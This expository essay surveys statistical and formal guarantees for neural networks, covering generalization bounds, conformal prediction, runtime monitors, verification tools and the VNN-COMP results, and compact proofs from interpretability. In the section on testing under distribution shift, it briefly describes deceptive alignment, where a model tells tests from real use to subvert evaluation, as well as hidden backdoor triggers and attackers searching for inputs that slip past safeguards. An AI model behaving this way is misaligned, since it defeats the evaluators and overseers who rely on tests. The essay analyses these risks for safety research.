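Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoided most of this penalty by counting only what training changed. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, and first trained a "teacher" version in the ordinary way on problems with checkable answers. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each to one of five values. If the whole change fits in 6,000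 bits, less than a kilobyte, 456,285 questions give a margin of about 7 percentage points.

The experiments covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' performance. A standard fine-tuning method that adjusts many more numbers in the same model gave only vacuous bounds. Nobody has yet shown that such severe compression works for models a hundred times larger.

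These numbers are weaker safety evidence than an ordinary test, though they are impressive for a theory that long produced nothing useful about large networks. If the developers have 4,096 fresh questions that played no part in training, they can fix the model, skip the compression and get a margin of about 2 points. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this themselves. The bound from training data also assumes that the original model was fixed before anyone drew the questions, which would be false if its earlier training included some of them.

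Bazinet and colleagues also need fresh data, but it doesn't need labels, so it is easier to collect. Without needing to change the large model, they train a simple surrogate model that has a tight error bound, then count how often the two disagree on new inputs. If the surrogate is wrong at most 8% of the time and the two disagree at most 3% of the time, the large model is wrong at most 11% of the time.

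Bounds are looser for *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment (*token*) of ordinary text. Early bounds treated each document as one data point, which left so few data points that researchers had to compress the models until the models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counted tokens instead and reached non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the method. Its models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so at 3 bits per parameter, the model's size is only 0.15 bits per training token. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of internal features a model uses, not by its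 parameters.

The table gives loss in bits per token. Lower is better, and each additional bit halves the probability the model gives the correct token, on average.

| Source and model | Measured loss | Guaranteed loss | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues, typical worked example | 2.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
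| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |

In Finzi and colleagues' example, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14% (a geometric average), while the bound guarantees about 2%. The guarantee covers a fresh next token after each passage in the training data, not a new passage, and it doesn't directly address whether the model's own text is true or harmless. GPT-2's guarantee is barely better than guessing. Useful guarantees are easier to get for narrower tasks. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports sound and reasonably tight bounds for recognising hate speech when only a final classifying layer is trained on top of a language model.

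### Guarantees for individual answers

A user who knows that a system has a 5% error rate still can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong. *Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

Suppose a network classifies objects on the road. Engineers take 999 labelled pictures that it did not train on and score how badly the true label fits each one, for example as one minus the probability the network gave that label. They use the 950th smallest score as a threshold. For a new picture, the system outputs every label whose score is no higher than this threshold. A clear picture might yield only "pedestrian", and a blurred one "pedestrian or cyclist".

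The set contains the true label with a probability of at least 95% if the 1,000 pictures (the new one and the other 999) are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new picture's true-label score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case the true label is in the set. Ties can only raise this probability. The proof doesn't require the network to be accurate, although a bad network will produce large and useless sets.

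Exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence, but it still excludes any systematic difference between the 999 pictures and the new one. The 95% is also an average, so if a tenth of the pictures come from night driving, the system could be right on 98% of daytime pictures and 68% of night-time ones and still meet its guarantee. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night if they think of the distinction and have enough pictures of each. The bounds on error rates in the previous sections are averages too.

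### When use does not resemble the test

All these guarantees assume that test cases and later cases come from the same source in the same way. Small departures from this assumption matter a lot when the claimed failure rate is small. Suppose one later input in 1,000 is of a kind that never occurred in testing, and the system fails on all of them. For Zhu and colleagues' students, these failures amount to a tenth of a percentage point, which is negligible next to a margin of 6 to 11 points. But for a system with no failures in a million trials, they make the true failure rate more than 300 times the supposed limit.

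Developers can restore a guarantee after a known distribution shift by collecting labelled data from the new conditions and testing again. Zhu and colleagues' bound for fixed models covers this case. This method does not work for shifts that nobody has noticed or that have not happened yet. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that shift will occur.

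Even a precise average over ordinary inputs doesn't measure the risk from people who want the system to fail. If one input in a billion gets past a safeguard, a million random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding it. An attacker can search for such an input deliberately and then use it repeatedly. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. An attacker with access to training could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

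Testing can miss rare catastrophes even if real use matches the test perfectly. A test of one million requests has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million requests, but a service that handles 100 million requests a day will produce that failure about ten times a day. That rate may be tolerable for rude replies but not for usable pathogen recipes. Both failures count equally in an error rate unless the testers weight them differently.

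The hardest case is a model that can distinguish tests from real use. Some language models write during a test that they suspect they are being tested. This suspicion doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, but if it does, the test cases and the real ones are no longer exchangeable, and a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason why testing can hardly rule out *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during evaluation in order to subvert it. Unlike other kinds of shift, this one depends on what the testers do, because any sign that distinguishes the test from real use could trigger the difference in behavior.

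### A guarantee for a monitored system

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues accept that absolute guarantees are unachievable for learned components in an open environment. They aim for a provable statistical guarantee, P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ for small ε and δ, and propose to reach it in two steps.

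Engineers begin with the complete system, such as a car in traffic, and write its requirements in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must happen over time ("if a pedestrian is ahead, the car stops before reaching them"). The word "pedestrian" in this formula depends on a learned detector, so engineers attach an error limit and a confidence level to it. If the detector's failures are independent of those of other parts, one error limit for the whole detector is enough. If they are correlated, as when fog hides pedestrians from two sensors at once, the engineers need a limit for each particular input.

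The other step is to establish those limits for the component. Bensalem and colleagues think a neural network alone can't be given a strong guarantee because its failures are too easy to find, so they pair it with a run-time monitor. Engineers record the network's internal features for many past decisions, group similar features, and draw a box around each group. The monitor accepts a new decision if its features fall in a box of good decisions and rejects it if they fall in a box of bad ones.

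This comes with two statistical bounds, one on the error rate inside each box and one on how often future inputs will land in the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining them for future work, so in 2023 the promised guarantee had not yet been worked out. The combination is easy if the monitor blocks every input outside the good boxes. The error rate among accepted inputs is then no higher than in the worst good box, and the second bound shows how often the car must manage without its detector. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that blocked every input would be perfectly safe but useless.

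The 3/n rule applies only to decisions that weren't used to draw the box. If engineers drew a box around 3,000 correct decisions, they need 3,000 fresh ones, all correct, to claim an error rate below 0.1%, or they must add a penalty like the one in PAC-Bayes. With 1,000 boxes, 95% confidence in all the limits at once requires 99.995% confidence in each, which raises 3/n to about 10/n. Even then, the guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. An input from an unfamiliar situation could still have internal features that fall in a good box.

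### Testing under weaker assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues, who argue for going beyond testing, agree that better testing can rest on weaker assumptions. In *adversarial testing*, people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail, instead of sampling ordinary ones. Developers can also randomly vary the conditions of a simulation, far beyond what they expect in use. If a determined search finds nothing, developers no longer have to assume that users will behave like the people in a test set, but they do have to assume that real attackers are not much better at searching than the testers were. That assumption is risky for a chatbot with millions of users, some of whom have more capable AI to help them search.

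Monitoring in use removes another assumption. If a company draws a random sample of real decisions every week and checks them, the sample comes from that week's actual conditions, including any shift since the original test. With 30,000 sampled decisions and no failures, fewer than one in 10,000 of that week's decisions went wrong, at 95% confidence. To be 95% confident in every weekly limit over a year, the company needs about 70,000 decisions a week, because 52 separate chances of error add up. Checking old records also gives a model no staged test to recognise, since every sampled decision was a real one. (The same records can help to confirm or refute a world model.)

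The company must still infer next week's behaviour from the weeks it has already sampled. Sampling will reveal a slow drift in time for the company to react, but not a sudden change or misbehaviour that occurs only when a rare opportunity arises. Monitoring therefore works well for failures that people can notice, survive and correct. When even one failure would be unacceptable, developers need evidence about inputs that nobody has sampled, such as a proof that covers every input in a region.

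## Proving properties of a trained neural network

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has sampled because a verification program calculates with whole ranges of inputs instead of single ones. A network with one input and two ReLU units (which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero) is small enough to verify by hand:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that this network outputs the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. A general method has to prove the bound from the weights alone. Testing can't prove it, because x has infinitely many possible values.

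The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, computes a range for each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5, because the method treats the two units as unrelated. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

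One remedy is to split the range at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is never positive, so ReLU(−x) is 0 and y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and y is again between 0 and 1. The two cases cover the whole range, which proves the property.

### Bounds that remember the input

*Linear bound propagation* replaces each range with straight lines that depend on the input. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. So ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without a split.

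For a lower bound, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but some slopes give tighter bounds than others. Slopes of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second give y ≥ x, which only shows that y is at least −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, improves its bounds by gradient ascent, which is closely related to the method used to train networks.

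Other programs track shared inputs with *zonotopes*, which represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that vary between −1 and 1. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) repeats an example from AI², an early such program from 2018. The two inputs are 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b and 2 + 0.5a + 0.5c, and one output is twice the first input minus the second. Intervals bound this output between −3 and 3. The zonotope gives 0.5a + b − 0.5c, which lies between −2 and 2, because subtracting the second input cancels half of the a in twice the first.

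Straight-line bounds can also be too loose. The network w = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) rises with x and levels off at 0.5, but the best bounds of this kind only show that w ≤ 0.75. A program can prove w ≤ 0.6 by *branch and bound*, which splits a unit into its two cases and bounds w again in each. If x ≤ 0, both units give zero, so w = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit is x and the second is at least x − 0.5, so w ≤ 0.5.

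If the bounds for a case are still too loose, the program splits another unit, and it drops any branch that the bounds have settled. Once every unit in a branch is fixed, the network is a linear function there and the program can solve that branch exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. Most programs search for a counterexample first, because trying to prove a false property wastes time.

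### Handing the problem to a solver

A verifier can also use a general-purpose solver to search for a counterexample. An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") handles constraints that combine true-or-false choices with arithmetic. For the first network, it searches for an x between −1 and 1 that gives y > 1.5. Each ReLU has two cases, so there are four combinations. In two of them, y equals x or −x, neither of which can exceed 1. The other two force x to be 0, so y is 0. No combination allows y > 1.5, so no counterexample exists.

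Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on this idea in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, by letting some ReLU equations be temporarily false while it repairs them one by one. It splits a unit into cases only if the repairs keep failing. NeuralSAT, a newer program, also records why a combination of cases failed, so it can skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

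Integer programming expresses each choice as a number a that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z between −1 and 1 and output r, the conditions are r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ a and r ≤ z + 1 − a. Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and a = 0 forces r = 0. Solvers usually start by allowing a to be any fraction between 0 and 1. Summing the last two conditions then gives r ≤ (z + 1)/2, the same upper bound that linear bound propagation uses. All these methods combine case splits with bounds that are quick to compute, and much of the difference between them is in how they choose the next split.

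### What a provable property looks like

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem. For a network N, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S, the verifier has to show that

for every x in X, N(x) is not in S.

Both sets must be defined in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs. For local robustness, X contains every picture whose pixel values are each within a small distance ε of the corresponding values in a test picture, and S contains the outputs that give a different label the highest score.

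Robustness is hard to prove even for small changes to the input. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be easy to verify, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network labelled 83.5% of test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. For changes of up to 8 levels, another network labelled 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were proved to stay correct. Networks trained without regard to proof label well over 90% of these photographs correctly. On a wider network, 14% of the proof attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

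A more useful kind of property comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It has 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five inputs describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for these networks. One is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

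Four of the rules apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The best programs now settle all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each, and many in about two seconds. They find that 139 of the properties hold, and for each of the 47 that do not, they produce a specific encounter that engineers can examine.

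These proofs cover every encounter in a stated range, whereas a robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one picture. That is possible because the five inputs are measured quantities with a known meaning. (Whether the aircraft then miss each other is a question about the whole control loop.)

### Why "never deceives" does not fit

For the property "this model never deceives anyone", S would have to contain all deceptive outputs. But whether an output such as "The shop is closed" is deceptive depends on whether the shop is open that day, what the model represents as true, and what the listener will conclude. The output numbers don't include this information. Someone could try to write the specification in terms of the network's internal activations, but they would first have to find out which activations represent what the model believes.

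The set X is also a problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts. A verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A verifier that reads the weights may be able to avoid this, as it does for the infinitely many values of x in the small network, but it needs a compact description of X, such as "all pictures within ε of this one". The phrase "all conversations in which someone might be misled" is not such a description.

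The competition benchmark safeNLP comes as close to this kind of property as current tools allow. It uses sentences from two datasets, one about users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one about medical queries. A language model turns every version of a sentence, including generated misspellings and paraphrases, into a list of numbers, and the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains those lists. The property is that a small classifier puts every point in the box into the right class. In 2026 it held for 418 of 1,080 boxes. A proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model. A paraphrase that was not generated for the benchmark can also fall outside the box.

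### How hard the problem is in theory

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true.

The translation from 3-SAT represents true as 1 and false as 0. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) then gives 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" fails and 0 when it holds. A network that adds up one such unit per clause can output zero exactly when all the clauses can be true together. Extra units exclude inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A method that quickly settled every property of every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and P would equal NP. The competition includes 100 networks built this way because their makers know the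 right answers in advance.

NP-completeness doesn't establish that verification takes exponential time. Arguments for exponential lower bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness result still stands, but lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported.

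This makes little practical difference so far. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps is faster than exponential, but for 1,000 variables it would still need about 10³⁰ steps. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also wouldn't verify networks equally fast, because translating a network's arithmetic into 3-SAT takes far more variables than the network has units.

Worst cases are also a poor guide to the networks people want to verify. An ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, but programs can settle many of its properties in two seconds. They can do this because many units are *stable*, meaning that their input stays positive, or stays negative, throughout X, so the programs don't need to split them into cases.

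A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have fewer stable units while computing exactly the same function. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled only 78% of the resulting problems, although a year later it settled all 120 in a new set. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes, and developers have some control over those weights during training.

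### The annual competition

The best measure of progress is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that started in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven programs, after an eighth team withdrew. There were 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended ones with less support. The organizers ran every program on cloud computers of equal cost, with a limit of about six hours per benchmark. A program earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. This penalty discourages unsound answers, but a program still gains on average by guessing if it is right more than 94% of the time.

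α,β-CROWN won by settling 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. In 2026 the competition grew to 13 programs, with 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones, and α,β-CROWN won again with 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it.

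These totals include many easy problems. SafeNLP alone supplied 1,080 of them in each year. In 2026, a deliberately basic program settled 46% of the regular problems by trying a quick search for counterexamples and then linear bounds without splitting. The table gives the share of problems that α,β-CROWN settled, by proof or counterexample, on some of the benchmarks. The problems often change from year to year, so small differences between years mean little.

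| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 100% | 100% |

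### Larger networks and transformers

VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its problems, while transformers about 2,000 times smaller were much harder to verify. The choice of problems partly explains this. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units stable. For the transformers, the benchmark's makers removed every problem that a simple method could prove or refute. Even so, the transformers are very modest networks, with two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60%.

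Transformers are also harder to bound. Their attention mechanism multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and straight lines fit a product badly over a wide range. The bounds also get looser with each layer. If every layer made the ranges 10% wider than necessary, the ranges after 50 layers would be 117 times too wide. Developers could keep the ranges small by training a network to react only weakly to changes in its input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* objects that this would also prevent the sharply focused attention that a model needs to carry out algorithms.

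Proofs about language models have covered parts of a network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds on single attention layers in GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and in the larger GPT-2 medium. It reports that linear bounds were tighter than interval bounds on small models but looser on GPT-2, so a method that works well on small networks may not work as well on larger ones. These bounds don't limit what the whole model writes, and current models are far larger than GPT-2.

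Memory also limits verification, because a verifier has to store bounds for every layer. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a program that reduces the memory needed by splitting the network into pieces. CoVeNN proves that the first piece always produces values in some set A, and then that the next piece behaves properly on everything in A. Each proof needs only one piece in memory.

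The difficulty is choosing A. Suppose someone cuts the first example network after its two ReLU units. If A only limits each unit's value to between 0 and 1, the second proof fails because the sum could be 2. If A also limits the sum to at most 1, the proof succeeds. CoVeNN refines its assumptions step by step like this. On 7 networks and 140 properties, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers. It uses an existing verifier on each piece, so it is only as sound as that verifier. Its assumptions are only sets of numbers, so they help complete a proof but don't explain what a piece of the network is for. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes another approach, which spreads the work over several processors.

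### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* avoids tracing bounds through layers, so it works on a network of any design, as long as the network is fast enough to run many times. It certifies a modified classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker has to move the picture to change that answer. Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "cat" for a fraction p of noisy copies, where p is more than half. Moving the picture by a distance d also moves its cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. The fraction of "cat" answers therefore can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(t) is the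 probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. This stays above one half, and "cat" remains the most common answer, as long as

d < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 1.16. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which each run from 0 to 1. Within this distance, an attacker could change one value from its minimum to its maximum, or change all 150,528 values in a photograph equally by less than one level out of 255.

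Nobody knows p exactly, so the certifier has to estimate it. If all of 100,000 noisy copies give "cat", p is above 0.9999 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is about 3.8σ. The remaining 0.1% is the chance of an unlucky sample. This is a statistical guarantee, but unlike one from an ordinary test, it doesn't assume that future pictures will resemble past ones, because the certifier generates the noise and so knows its distribution.

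Smoothing takes thousands of runs of the network for every certificate, and the noise makes the network less accurate. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, against changes of distance less than 0.5. Smoothing also shows only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong.

### False proofs and rounding errors

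Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a report that a property holds usually requires trusting the whole verification program. Kaulen and colleagues included a benchmark of 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hidden from the usual searches. NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA, another verifier, reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, although its developers had designed the benchmark. On a revised version in 2026, α,β-CROWN also gave a wrong answer.

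Some programs in the competition don't offer strict proofs. NNV has a mode for large networks based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. This may explain why NNV reported in 2025 that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties held, even though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29. If those counterexamples were right, at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a proof is false. In 2026 the verifier ACT reported proving all 200 properties in a transformer benchmark, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This result is surprising because ACT came tenth overall and settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems. The transformer benchmark's makers had removed problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

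A further problem is that computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In common 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add a network's numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on each. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another.

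The 2025 organizers therefore scored everything twice. One rule accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the evaluation machine, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The choice of rule hardly changed the ranking but greatly changed the number of proofs counted as false. SobolBox, which samples inputs and whose "holds" verdicts are acknowledged to be unsound, reported that 816 safeNLP properties held. Of these, 21 were counted as wrong under the exact rule and 403 under the tolerant one.

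As a compromise, the organizers decided that in 2026 a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly. It counts against another program's proof only if it also violates the output conditions exactly in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but doesn't count against the proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that although this makes borderline cases reproducible, the results still depend on the machine.

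Rounding can undermine a proof because both the verifier and the deployed network round their numbers. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, allows for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors. Engineers can also leave a margin, since a property that holds by only a millionth might fail on another machine. In the first example, the proof shows that y ≤ 1 and the property only requires y ≤ 1.5, so the property would still hold after any realistic rounding error.

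To guard against false proofs caused by software bugs, Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a proof with each "holds" verdict that a separate program can check. Some researchers already generate such proofs. People would then have to trust a small proof checker instead of a large verifier, which would be especially useful for AI-written programs like Vibecheck.

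## Shortening a proof by understanding the network

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives the same output for x and −x, because changing the sign only swaps the values of its two units. Someone who notices this can prove that y ≤ 1.5 by checking x from 0 to 1 and skipping the negative half. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, look for such facts in larger networks. With a correct account of the computation, a proof can cover thousands of cases by checking one.

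### The largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this on 151 small transformers. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run every model on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and requires no understanding of the model. But it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64, so four numbers was the longest input they could feasibly check this way.

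They worked out from the models' parameters that the models compute the answer in two steps. First, the attention mechanism gives each number in the input a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 when the number goes up by one. The model then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers hardly matters. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 receives about 53% of the total weight, so the model answers 40.

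A proof can use this account to skip cases. Because attention computes a weighted average, a mixture of two small numbers can't push the model toward a wrong answer more than the worse of the two does alone. For the input 7, 31, 50, 20, the proof checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 7, 7, 50, 20 and 31, 31, 50, 20. If the model answers 50 to all of these, it must also answer 50 to the original. The proof then needs to check only combinations of three numbers, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of input length. A shorter proof treats all numbers well below the largest as a group and assumes each is as harmful as the worst of them.

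| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, with simplified weights | 2 million | 61.0% |

Reducing the operations from 34 million to 2 million is unimportant for a vocabulary of 64. But for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the cube of the vocabulary size is 50,000 times its square.

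A mistaken explanation can't produce a false proof here, because each method comes with a theorem that its calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this design. If the researchers had misunderstood a model, the calculation would have returned an accuracy bound too low to be useful. The bound therefore also tests the explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess mechanistic explanations produced by any method.

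These proofs are an inefficient way to measure average accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test on 10,000 random inputs would show with 95% confidence that a model's true accuracy is at most 1.2 percentage points below its measured accuracy. A proof removes the 5% chance of an unlucky sample, but the 95.3% bound allows for errors on about 790,000 inputs, while the average model is wrong on about 13,000. Proving a property that has to hold on every input would require a much tighter argument.

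### The part nobody can explain

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because no explanation matches the weights exactly, and a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose two parts of a network add 3 and −2 to the score of the right answer on one input, and −2 and 3 on another. The total is 1 both times, but a proof that bounds each part separately can guarantee only that the total is at least −4. Gross and colleagues recovered some of this loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before bounding them. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%.

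The errors also compound. In the matrix that determines attention, the pattern "larger numbers get more weight" is about 600 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so dropping the rest from a proof adds little error. But this matrix is a product of several smaller ones, and multiplying them out takes time. When the researchers simplified each smaller matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless.

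This happened in a single-layer network. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, even a researcher with unlimited patience couldn't always find a short proof, because there might not be one.

### Compact proofs since 2024

Those transformers lacked the ReLU layers that ordinary transformers have. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains such a layer in models that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Each of the layer's 512 neurons contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the exact area is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is one of a few frequencies the model has learned. The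 cosine is largest when c is the right answer. Mathematicians know how to bound the gap between rectangles and a smooth curve, so the researchers could bound the layer's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

Compact proofs have also helped settle a disagreement. Two research teams had given different explanations of networks that learn to combine permutations, ways of rearranging a set of objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to turn both explanations into proofs and got no useful bound on accuracy from either. Using their own explanation, which draws on both, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects. The proof ran three times faster than brute force, a modest speedup for so much analysis. The case shows that specialists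 can publish a plausible explanation that leaves out too much to support a proof.

For each of these proofs, a person had to study one kind of model on one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build such proofs automatically from a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of a few features. The proof follows these features through the layers and keeps a limit on the total error. At each layer, it multiplies the limit by the most that layer could magnify an error, then adds the layer's own error. If ten layers could each double an error and each added 0.01, the final limit on the error would be about 10.

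The paper tested crosscoders on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The error terms were too large to usefully bound the whole model, although the bound within a single ReLU layer was not vacuous. Much of the difficulty is that several features act on the same neuron at once. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but made its description of the model's activity about 20% less accurate. So researchers can train for explanations that are easier to use in proofs, but they are still far from a proof about even this small language model.

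### Estimates that give up certainty

Gross and colleagues suggest that dropping worst-case assumptions may be one way to avoid compounding errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is developing *heuristic arguments*, which use a network's weights to calculate what it will probably do and fill the gaps with reasonable presumptions. The main presumption is that two quantities are independent unless someone has pointed out a connection.

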